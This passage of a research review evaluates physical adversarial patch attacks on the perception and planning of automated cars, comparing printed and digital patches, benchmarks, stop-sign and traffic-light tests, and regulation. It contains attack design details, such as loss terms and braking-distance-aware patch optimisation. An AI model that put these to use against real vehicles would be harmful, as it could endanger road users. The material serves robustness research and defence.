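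Changes in lighting affected the printed and digital patches very differently. With the camera's exposure fixed, brightening the room turned parts of the picture pure white, and the printed patch stopped working. The digital patch kept working over the same range of brightness. Schack and colleagues then lit the scene with a coloured lamp and trained a small neural network to find the digital colour change that best matched it. The detector's mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 with the digital colour change, so the digital test made the attack look much stronger than it was.

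*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that patches which worked on digital aerial pictures failed completely when the researchers printed them and photographed them from above in a desert. The researchers consider the change of scale a plausible cause, but they also note that the digital and physical tests used different pictures.

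These experiments show that a printed patch is generally weaker than a digital copy of it, which supports the direction of Metzen and colleagues' argument. They all attacked undefended models, so they do not show how a hardened model would respond.

### Printed patches on real traffic lights

Pavlitska and colleagues took one kind of attack from image files to a driving car. They had access to the weights of the detectors, none of which had a defence. The patch sits directly under the traffic light, like a poster on the pole, and is meant to turn red into green while the detector still draws its box around the light. Its loss has four weighted terms:

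$$L = \alpha L_{cls} + \beta L_{bbox} + \gamma L_{tv} + \delta L_{green}$$

The term L_cls pushes the label towards the wrong colour, L_bbox keeps the predicted box on the light, and L_tv is the total variation penalty. L_green penalises green areas on the patch, which the detector might otherwise report as a separate green light. For each light in a training picture, the program resized the patch to two or three times the light's width and took ten gradient steps.

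The first tests ran the detectors YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 on image files from four datasets. The label term and the smoothness penalty alone were enough to make the detectors label red lights as green. The Bosch dataset was the easiest to attack, perhaps because it has only four classes, while the others have 7, 16 and 20. On two of the other datasets, the patch also hid lights or produced false ones. A patch meant to make the detector label red arrows as green also made it confuse different green arrows, whose symbols look much alike.

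Metzen and colleagues had used the same Bosch dataset, where their best patch, placed at random positions, lowered the undefended detector's recall only from 0.47 to 0.37. A patch placed under the traffic light and designed to make the detector report a particular colour seems a much stronger attack. The comparison is rough because the detectors differ and Pavlitska and colleagues show example pictures but no success rates.

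For the first printed tests, the researchers used a mobile traffic light of the kind used at construction sites and photographed it from 2 to 10 m away. The detectors found it reliably only from more than 6 m, because up close it looked larger than the lights in their training data. Without a patch, a YOLOv7 trained on the Bosch dataset did best on 388 labelled pictures of this light, with an mAP of 0.996. To prepare the patch for print, the researchers added small random rotations and shifts and changed the brightness by a random factor of 0.4 to 1.6.

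The researchers tried patches 45, 60 and 75 cm wide, or 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the width of the light. The smallest stopped suppressing the red light as the distance grew. The two larger ones performed about equally well at every distance.

With the box term L_bbox, the digital patch made the detector report a green light and kept the box in place. The printed version only suppressed the red light, and the detector reported no green one. In a map of the regions that influenced the detector, only the patch made without the term had an area near its top that the detector associated strongly with green, which may explain the failure in print.

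The printed colour flip therefore seems to combine a hiding attack with an appearing attack. The patch suppresses the red light and shows something nearby that the detector mistakes for a green one. This matters for MAT because hiding was easy to prevent in its traffic-light test, while false lights on or near the patch caused most of the remaining damage.

Pavlitska and colleagues ran their last tests with an automated research car based on an Audi Q5 at a closed test site in Karlsruhe. The car's traffic-light software, ATLAS, runs a separate YOLO model on each of two camera streams and combines their detections with earlier frames and a detailed map. The researchers trained the patches on pictures of three traffic lights at the test site, so the attack was tailored to that site. Neither the box term nor the green penalty led to a successful attack. ATLAS tolerates small errors in the box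 as long as the box stays close to the light's position on the map.

The software stopped most variants of the attack:

- False lights had no effect, because ATLAS discards lights that do not fit the map.
- When the patch hid the light, ATLAS reported an unknown state.
- At junctions with several lights for the same lane, the unattacked light overrode the attacked one.
- A flip in a single frame was not enough, because the wrong label had to persist over many frames and with the right arrow direction.

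At junctions with a single light, the patch only slightly lowered the confidence in the red light under a bright, clear sky, but under clouds it could change the prediction from red to green, though not consistently. This fits the indoor result that printed patches fail in overexposed pictures, but Pavlitska and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

The patch's effect also depended on distance. At medium distances, the label flipped reliably and the car drove on towards the red light without slowing down. Below 7 m, ATLAS sometimes recovered the correct colour, and the car alternated between keeping its speed and braking fully. Below 2 m, it always recognised the red light, but so late that the car stopped beyond the stop line. The stated test range of 1 to 7 m conflicts with the reported flips at greater distances, so the exact range is unclear.

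An 80 by 80 cm patch worked better than 60 cm or 40 cm ones, and Pavlitska and colleagues consider anything larger unrealistic. With the focal length assumed above, this patch would be 400 pixels wide at 2 m and cover almost 18% of the frame. It stopped working at that distance, so a patch does not always become more effective as it fills more of the frame. The light also appears larger up close, which makes its true colour easier to recognise.

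The study shows that a printed patch can make an automated car run a red light under some conditions, but it gives little indication of how often, since the researchers do not report the number of runs. It is also unclear whether a MAT-trained detector would have resisted the patch, because Metzen and colleagues never attacked the colour of a light directly.

### Where a printed patch works: the operational envelope

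Most of these tests sample only a few views. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, instead measure the full range of conditions under which one fixed patch succeeds, which they call its operational envelope:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\,c \in C \mid s(c) = 1\,\}$$

C is the set of viewing conditions, such as distances, angles and zoom settings, and s(c) is 1 if the attack succeeds under condition c and 0 otherwise.

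To test many conditions without photographing each one, Yuan and Zhang rebuild a real scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. A program fits the blobs to photographs taken from many sides and can then draw the scene from new positions. Yuan and Zhang compute a patch for one view, attach it to the surface of the object in the rebuilt scene, and draw the result from thousands of other positions.

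They tested the method on seven real objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, with an average of about 305 pictures per object. They printed each patch, stuck it on the object, photographed it, and rendered the same views in the reconstructed scene. For comparison, they tested the usual shortcut of warping a flat patch to fit the view and pasting it onto the picture. The target was an image classifier, and the table gives the attack success rate in percent.

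| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
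| All | all | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

Yuan and Zhang summarise the last row as 99.30% agreement with the printed patches for AdvScene and 93.54% for the flat overlay. Each figure is 100 minus the difference between the average success rates, in percentage points. Errors in opposite directions therefore cancel out, and the figures do not measure how many individual pictures each method predicted correctly. The overlay scores as high as 93.54% only because its success rates are far too high in some rows and too low in others.

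The overlay matches the printed patch least well at close, oblique views, where the overlay succeeded in 60% of pictures and the printed patch almost never did. The flat overlay stays clearly visible at an angle where the printed patch is hard to see. In six of the eight rows, however, the printed patch succeeded more often than the overlay.

This means that a digital test of one particular patch can overestimate or underestimate the printed patch's effect, and that it can still underestimate the effect when random rotations are added. It does not refute the stronger-threat argument, which concerns the best digital patch and not a copy of a given printed one.

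AdvScene overstated the success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points beyond 3 m, probably because the patch covers few pixels there and small errors in the rebuilt scene matter more. Yuan and Zhang therefore rely mainly on results from near and medium distances. A car needs to recognise a sign from tens of metres, so these results cover little of the range that matters for driving.

With that caution, they applied the method to 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with roadside signs, using 2,457 views of each. Patches usually worked near the view they were computed for and weakened as the camera moved away. In driving scenes, the range of views where a patch worked was lopsided, because a car passes a sign on one side only. The range also differed between two detectors, YOLOv8 and the transformer RT-DETR, on the same scenes.

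The same method made it possible to test the common techniques for keeping patches effective when printed. Without expectation over transformations, a patch worked at almost no view except its original one. Randomly changing perspective, scale and rotation during the optimisation greatly widened the range of views where the patch worked, while random blur and noise alone had almost no effect. The non-printability score and the total variation penalty hardly changed that range. A larger patch succeeded more often but still failed at steep angles and long distances.

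### Photographed, rendered and simulated benchmarks

Benchmarks built from photographs of printed patches avoid simulation errors. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) collected 1,011 phone photographs of 60 printed patches, taken by 20 volunteers in public places. Each patch was 25 cm wide and was an appearing attack, which made one of three detectors report an object that was not there, such as an apple or a person.

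The table compares printed patches with the same patches pasted into photographs. It shows the share of patches on which the detector reported the intended object and the share on which it reported any object. Each detector was tested on the patches computed for it.

| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, printed | Any object, digital | Any object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
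| Faster R-CNN | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| RetinaNet | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| SSD | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Patch size may explain much of the gap. The digital patches covered 5 to 25% of the picture, while the printed ones typically covered about 2%. Among patches that covered less than 10%, Faster R-CNN reported the intended object on 15% of the printed ones and 7% of the digital ones. The digital patches remained stronger against the other two detectors, and also when a report of any object counted as success. The "any object" figures probably overstate the attack's effect, since detectors often labeled square patches as kites and the pictures include no ordinary posters for comparison.

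APRICOT captures the effects of real ink, paper, phone cameras and daylight, but it cannot test a new defence properly. Braunegg and colleagues computed the patches for three particular detectors, so a MAT-trained model would face only transfer attacks and would look more robust than it is. The benchmark also contains no hiding attacks on road objects, and its photos come from phones rather than car cameras.

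In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) rendered digital patches onto 14,651 traffic signs in real street photographs. For each sign they worked out a perspective transformation and two lighting values, α and β, and changed each patch value P to αP + β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, black becomes a dark grey of 0.2 and white a light grey of 0.7, so the patch loses half its contrast. They chose these transformations by comparing rendered patches with 44 pairs of photographs of 11 real signs in four scenes, each pair showing a sign with and without a printed patch.

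The benchmark can be used to directly check the simpler tests common in earlier work, which place one synthetic sign on many backgrounds. Hingun and colleagues used patches that cover part of the sign to attack a normal Faster R-CNN and one hardened by adversarial training. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Patch on the sign | Normal, synthetic | Normal, REAP | Hardened, synthetic | Hardened, REAP |
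|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 25 × 25 cm | 73.1 | 39.2 | 43.9 | 5.1 |
| One, 25 × 51 cm | 88.3 | 56.1 | 77.3 | 23.5 |
| Two, 25 × 51 cm each | 99.6 | 82.0 | 98.8 | 53.6 |

The synthetic test overstated the attack's success rate in every row, by 18 to 54 points. Lighting explained more of the difference than perspective did. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the success rate rose by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for another detector, YOLOF. Metzen and colleagues pasted their patches at full contrast, so in this respect their test was probably harder for the model than a printed patch would be.

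The hardened detector is the closest thing to a realistic test of patch training like MAT's. Its training took five gradient steps per patch and started each search from the patch stored in the previous epoch, a simpler method similar to MAT's meta-patches. The detector resisted the small patch almost completely, but more than half of the attacks with two larger patches on the sign succeeded. This supports the concern that a detector can be less robust when an attacker uses larger patches, or more of them, than it was tested against.

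The attacks in REAP may have been too weak, however. Hingun and colleagues gave the attacker only 50 pictures per kind of sign in this comparison. When they fitted a separate small patch to each sign, the success rate against the hardened detector rose from 5.1% to 16.0%. Another hardened detector, DINO, found more signs with patches than without, and they suspect it had overfitted to the training patches. Their simple lighting formula also leaves out shadows across the sign and the printer's colour errors.

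Simulators give researchers full control over the scene. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, Zhu and colleagues put their patches on the rear and side panels of trucks and collected images from several viewpoints. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) uses simulated billboards. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) used only 20 scenes, but it rendered the patches inside the simulator, so they received the same light as the scene. The evaluation it builds on had pasted them into finished images.

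The weakness of a simulator is that its images look different from real ones. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that freely available YOLO detectors perform worse on CARLA images than on real ones. A detector that is already unsure is probably easier to fool, so an attack may look stronger in the simulator than on the road. However, a simulator lets researchers test the complete driving software, which they can't do with a set of photographs. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested whole driving systems this way and found that parts other than the neural network can change the outcome of an attack.

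### In which direction the MAT test errs

Each difference between the digital traffic-light test and a poster on a street pushes the estimate of robustness in some direction.

| What the test left out | Likely effect on the estimated robustness |
|---|---|
| Loss of colour, contrast and fine detail in print | Too low |
| Distances at which the poster is under 64 pixels wide | Too low |
| Distances at which the poster is over 64 pixels wide | Too high |
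| A position chosen by the attacker, such as directly under the light | Too high |
| A patch optimised for one junction | Too high |
| Several posters at once | Too high |
| An attack on the colour of the light | Too high |
| Tilted posters | Unclear |
| Changes in exposure | Unclear, as they can weaken the patch or darken the light |

Large losses in patch effectiveness after printing are well documented, so the digital result probably overstates the threat from a single poster more than about 12 m away. At closer range, it is not a reliable upper limit on the threat. None of these experiments tested an attacker-chosen position or an attack on the colour against a hardened traffic-light detector.

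### A physical test for a MAT-trained detector

A suitable experiment would need only methods and equipment from existing studies. It would use three versions of one traffic-light detector, one each trained with standard training, UAT and MAT, and a mobile traffic light like the one in Karlsruhe.

1. The team computes a separate patch against each detector for each of three goals: hiding the light, adding a false one and turning red into green. The search includes random changes of size, perspective and brightness, several starting patterns, and pictures of the test site. This gives nine patches.
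2. It prints them on matt boards 80 cm wide and adds a blank board, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of any object under the light. It also takes pictures with no board.
3. It photographs these eleven set-ups with a car camera at eight distances from 5 to 50 m, three angles, and in both sunny and overcast weather. That makes 528 pictures per round, and every detector can process all of them afterwards.
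4. Into each picture without a board, a program pastes the same digital patch at the place, size and tilt that the board would have. It then optimises a new digital patch for that exact position.
5. The team reports recall, false lights and colour errors for each condition separately, since an average can hide a failure at one distance.

The results of Bagley and colleagues jumped between neighbouring distances even in a controlled indoor test, so each condition needs several repetitions. They showed their patches on a screen, but sunlight would probably wash out a screen outdoors, so printed boards are the better choice there.

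Pictures taken during one approach to a patch are so similar that they count as a single trial. If a patch never succeeds in 60 separate approaches, its true success rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 approaches without a success.

The fourth step tests the stronger-threat argument. If the argument is right, the newly optimised digital patch should do at least as much damage as the printed board under every condition. Where the board does more damage, either the search for the digital patch was too weak or the board changed something outside its own area, such as the camera's exposure.

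## From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

Tests on photographs measure how often a detector errs on single images. A car receives a stream of frames, often 20 or more a second, and several other programs process the detections before it brakes or steers. Whether an error changes the driving depends more on which frames it affects than on how many.

### The stretch of road that counts

The tracking program usually starts to follow an object only after H detections in a row and drops it only after R misses in a row. Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, uses H = 4 and R = 6, and that one research tracker uses H = 4 and R = 40. At 20 frames a second, 40 frames last two seconds, in which a car at 30 mph covers 27 metres. A patch that hides an object only in scattered frames does not make such a tracker drop it.

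Braking distance also limits the attack. A car travelling at v m/s and braking at a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. The table uses the two decelerations that Wang and colleagues tested, a gentle one of 3.4 m/s² and a maximum of 6.0 m/s².

| Speed | Gentle braking | Maximum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 18 m | 10 m |
| 30 mph | 26 m | 15 m |
| 35 mph | 36 m | 20 m |

A hiding attack has to keep a stop sign out of the tracker from the point where the detector would normally first find it until the car reaches its braking distance. If the detector finds the sign before then and the tracker keeps it, the car is already slowing down. Once the car is inside its braking distance, it cannot stop in time even if the detector then finds the sign, so the patch's effect at closer range hardly matters.

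### Printed stop signs and a simulated car

To test whether known attacks achieve this, Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three earlier attacks: RP₂ (the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They put each sign at the roadside, filmed it with a phone from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often the detector found it in each of nine stretches of that distance.

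A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign while a program randomly deleted detections of the sign at the measured rates. The car also used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and the speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. The simulation ran each of five pairings of attack and detector ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs.

The strongest pairing, RP₂ against YOLOv2, had a 71.2% success rate against the detector, and the five pairings averaged about 45%. None of the attacks made the car run the stop sign. With SIB against YOLOv3, for example, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just outside the braking distance at 30 mph. If each frame independently has a 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance of six misses in a row is below one in a million.

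The 71.2% figure also overstates the patch's effect. It is an average over all nine stretches, including those beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 never detected even the clean sign. By the same average, the detector missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

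The absence of violations depends partly on how hard the car brakes. In a later test at 35 mph, the original FTE attack against YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and gentle braking, and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open driving system. With maximum braking it caused none. The random deletion probably also favoured the car, because real misses tend to cluster, and clustered misses make a tracker drop an object.

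### A patch designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then changed two things in how the attacks choose their training pictures. The earlier attacks resized the sign at random, with every size equally likely. But the sign's width s in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance, and a car at constant speed spends the same time on every metre of road, so the time it sees the sign at size s is proportional to 1/s². The new attack draws sizes with the probability

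$$p(s_i) = \frac{1/s_i^2}{\sum_k 1/s_k^2}$$

so a sign 30 pixels wide comes up nine times as often as one 90 pixels wide. The other change limits the sizes to those the camera sees between the first normal detection and the braking distance. The search then stops spending effort on close views, where success would come too late to matter.

They printed the new signs and repeated the test. The table gives the share of ten runs in which the car ran the stop sign.

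| Detector and speed | Original attack | Realistic sizes | Critical range | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The average violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. The 10% result for YOLOv5 at 25 mph required adding a total variation penalty. Wang and colleagues left out the other three combinations of detector and speed because the car sometimes ran the sign in those cases even without an attack.

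Faster cars were easier to fool. They need more distance to brake, so the attack only has to work while the sign is still far away and small. For the same reason, a detector that recognises signs from farther away would help even if it were no more resistant to patches at close range.

With pedestrians, an older patch on a T-shirt, without either change, led to collisions in 47% of the simulated runs on average, and the redesigned one in 82%. The finding that earlier attacks had no effect on the vehicle therefore applies only to stop signs. All these attacks were white-box, and Wang and colleagues note that it is unclear whether they would work on a real automated car.

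### Thirty attempts on four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues had no access to the weights of the models in the commercial cars they studied, so they relied on transfer attacks. They chose RP₂, SIB and FTE, the three hiding attacks already reported to work on unfamiliar models, and computed each on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN. The four cars had five functions to attack, because one recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits and one recognised both. This gave 30 combinations of attack, model and function, each tested in three runs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure.

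An attack counted as successful if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. No attack succeeded in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar models in the original papers. FTE, the strongest attack in those papers at 89.8%, failed on every car. RP₂, the weakest at 18.9%, hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs when computed on Faster R-CNN, and SIB computed on YOLOv5 did the same to the same car. Results on research models therefore did not reliably predict which attack would work on which car.

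With only three runs, an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would take so long that the sunlight would change. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts all sales of each brand, and they tested only one model per brand.

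### A car that remembers the sign

The low success rate led Wang and colleagues to test how the cars store a sign. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. A stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the sign's position, and a new speed limit appeared at that point. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. Ordinary tracking typically drops an object within three seconds, whereas these cars kept the sign until they had passed it, however long that took.

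If a car remembers the signs it detects, hiding a sign becomes harder and making the car detect a false one becomes easier. Suppose the car has ten chances to detect a sign during an approach, and the outcomes are independent. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time must succeed at all ten, which happens in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time needs to succeed once, which happens in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of approaches. Real outcomes are not independent, since a patch that fails in one frame usually fails in the next. If the outcomes were always the same within an approach, the two rates would stay at 90% and 10%. The real rates therefore lie between 35% and 90% for hiding and between 10% and 65% for appearing.

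Wang and colleagues turn the idea into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_{HA}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_{AA}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

Here d is the distance over which the detector normally finds the sign. It is divided into n stretches, and fⁱ is the attack's per-frame success rate in stretch i. The car's speed is v, and t is the shortest time the sign must be in view to be memorised, so d/(vt) is the number of chances to memorise it. For the same per-frame rates, SysAA is never lower than SysHA. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, SysHA is 3% and SysAA is 97%.

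They printed the stop signs again and measured them at distances from 30 metres down to zero. The table compares the average over frames with SysHA, both for the detector used to compute the patch and for six that were not used to compute it.

| Attack | White-box, frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
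| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP₂ and FTE have a lower SysHA in the white-box test than in the transfer test, although their average over frames is higher in the white-box test. SysHA is a product, so a low hiding rate over one range of distances can make the whole score low. White-box RP₂ hid the sign in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres.

For appearing attacks, the ranking reverses. SIB's appearing version succeeded in about a third as many frames as its hiding version in the white-box test, but its SysAA was 87.6%. On unfamiliar detectors, its SysAA was still 64.2%, about five times the SysHA of 12.4%.

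SysHA depends strongly on t, the time required for the memory, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. At 30 mph, the white-box rates for RP₂ give a SysHA of about 15% if t is one second and about 2% if it is half a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds.

The formula also implies that a car at 5 mph has six times as many chances to memorise a sign as at 30 mph, so the slow road test made hiding a sign harder than it would be in traffic. Memorisation cannot explain all the failed attacks, though, because all six also failed on the one car of the four that did not memorise its stop sign.

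### Which errors a hardened detector can afford

Because the car remembers signs, even a small improvement in the detector's resistance to hiding attacks can greatly reduce the chance that it misses a sign altogether. If training lowers a hiding attack's success rate at each of ten independent moments from 90% to 50%, the chance that the sign stays hidden throughout falls from 35% to 0.1%. A similar improvement against false signs helps much less, because lowering the rate per moment from 50% to 10% still leaves a 65% chance that the car memorises a false sign. The rate per moment would have to fall to about 0.5% to bring that chance below 5%.

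This is a problem for a sign reader trained with a method like MAT, because nearly all the damage left in MAT's detector test came from false detections. An average over frames, such as mAP, would understate the effect of those detections on a car that memorises signs. The test did not include sign readers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A car with a map of traffic lights can discard a false light that does not fit the map, as in the Karlsruhe road test. Most of the errors left after MAT would then do no harm, unless the attacker hangs the poster where the false light falls close to a real one. A single wrong colour reading also does not stay in the car's memory for long, because lights change colour.

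Maps help less with signs, because road crews put up temporary speed limits and stop signs that no map contains, and a car that ignored them would be unsafe. Commercial cars seem not to check signs against a map anyway. For 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found nothing in the websites or manuals to indicate that the system uses anything but the camera. Their test signs stood on a rooftop where no map would list them, so map data cannot explain the attacks that failed.

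For mislabelling attacks, such as the altered speed-limit signs of Morgulis and colleagues, the effect on the car depends on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory. If the car keeps its first reading, the pattern has to work from far away, where it covers few pixels. If the car uses its latest reading, the pattern only has to work just before the car passes the sign. Wang and colleagues left this question to later research.

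### Planners without a separate detector

Some newer systems, called end-to-end planners, use one network to turn camera pictures directly into a path, and have no detector whose results a tracker or map could check. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners with similar designs. Each computes a map-like view of the surroundings, scores each path in a fixed set, and returns the path with the highest score. If a safe path scores 2.1 and a dangerous one 2.0, a small change in the picture can reverse their order.

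Their method, DERAIL, increases a loss with three terms, which push the chosen path forward at speed, towards the edge of the road, and into sudden braking. They optimised one universal patch for each planner with this method and pasted it onto nearby vehicles in recorded driving scenes, covering half of the box around each vehicle. In a separate test without a patch, they changed every pixel of the front camera's image by up to 8 out of 255, with a new change for each frame. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the car's fault.

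| Planner | No patch | Random pattern | Universal patch | Clean pictures, pixel test | Pixel-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 11.3% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 9.5% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 25.8% |

The patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate about tenfold but barely affected GTRS-DP. GTRS-Dense was the most resistant to the pixel-level attack, probably because it combines several scores, including separate ones for collisions and staying on the road. The two tests are not directly comparable because GTRS-Dense's clean collision rate was 0.7% in one and 7.9% in the other.

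The planners did worse in these tests than the stop-sign system did in simulation, but the tests covered less of the vehicle's system. The benchmark, NAVSIM, scores one planned path per recorded scene and doesn't update the planner's view as the car moves. A real car plans again many times a second and might correct a bad path. The tested planners also had no program to check the chosen path before the car follows it, which Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding. All the patches were digital and white-box.

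Errors must last to affect a car that keeps updating its plan, according to *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to make the driving agent SimLingo stop in the CARLA simulator by putting a red flower with a hidden stop-sign pattern on pedestrians' T-shirts. A single pedestrian, standing or walking, never stopped the car in ten runs. Neither did two standing pedestrians who each wore half of the pattern. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in its view, it stopped in 5 of 10 runs.

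The controls weaken that result. With two walking pedestrians, the plain flower without the hidden pattern stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and ordinary T-shirts did so in 1 of 10. Ten runs are too few to distinguish 5 stops from 3. SimLingo also already drove cautiously at the junction and reported stop signs there with no pedestrians in sight. The difference between standing and walking pedestrians is clearer, as no configuration with standing pedestrians produced a stop.

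An attacker can make the effect last by changing the pattern while driving. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a car with a screen on its back that drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim. A camera tracks the victim's steering, and a program picks the next pattern from a prepared set, in which each pattern is computed to cause a certain steering angle. The attack led the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, both with SimLingo and with a smaller driving model. Heavy rain and reflections off the screen weakened it. On short routes, smoothing the camera image with LGS, the filter for abrupt pixel differences, cut successful hijacks of the smaller model from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14.

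Sun and colleagues also hijacked a small DonkeyCar indoors, using a phone as the screen. An attacker with a screen is stronger than one who hangs up a poster, because a printed patch cannot change when the car starts to correct itself. Their results show that an attacker can control the steering of such models through the camera, but they do not include the success rate of any fixed pattern.

### Tests on small robot cars

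*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) measured attacks on two physical robot cars that drive at 1 to 2 metres per second. A small network finds the point on the road to steer towards, and a simple controller follows it. Each attack had ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack. The reported measurements come from the more powerful robot.

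PGD, computed on the robot and applied to the camera images, shifted the steering by 0.42 on the robot's scale. Its computation also cut the frame rate by 68.5%. The slowdown alone probably does not explain the steering error, because attacks that only delayed or dropped frames cut the frame rate by about 75% but shifted the steering by less than 0.1. False lane lines from a projector shifted the steering by 0.27 with almost no extra computation.

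The robots had one camera, no map and no second sensor, so the network's errors directly affected how they drove. Except in the projector test, Nguyen and colleagues assumed an attacker who had already broken into the software, and they tested no printed patches. The experiment confirms that a perception error can steer a physical vehicle when nothing checks it, but it does not measure how often a patch would cause such an error.

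### Overstated or untested

The stop-sign experiments are the main evidence that the threat is overstated. Attacks with high success rates on research detectors caused no violations in the main simulation and failed in 28 of 30 attempts on commercial cars, even though the researchers could place the signs as they liked. Tracking, memory and braking distance make the attack harder because the attacker has to hide an object for the whole approach. The patch is also weaker when it is printed and when it is used on a model with weights it was not optimised against.

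However, these experiments cover a narrow part of what an attacker could try. The commercial cars faced only hiding attacks, which memory makes harder, and only patterns computed without regard to the car's braking distance. The redesigned patches, which succeeded in simulation, need the detector's weights, and nobody in these studies tried them on a commercial car. The slow speed also favoured the cars. Wang and colleagues list only one previous appearing attack tried on a commercial car, a Tesla, although by their own measure false signs should work much better than hiding real ones.

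The evidence suggests that a printed hiding patch taken from the research literature is unlikely to make a given production car miss a sign, though it occasionally will. We can be less confident about false signs, patches tailored to one system, and end-to-end planners. Neither study by Wang and colleagues tested a detector known to be trained against patches, so the effect of such training on a whole vehicle is still unmeasured.

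### What the rules ask

Three existing texts touch on such attacks, but none sets a test for them, and none specifies how large a patch a car must withstand or how often it may fail. UN Regulation 155, which governs the cybersecurity of new vehicle types in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it, requires a risk assessment covering a list of known threats and any other relevant risk. The list does not name adversarial patches, so they fall only under other relevant risks. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, manufacturers should show that wrong outputs of an AI component do not create an unreasonable risk at vehicle level. Article 15 of the EU AI Act names adversarial examples and requires high-risk systems to have measures against them where appropriate. It does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to EU vehicle approval law.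 The Act only obliges the Commission to take these requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.
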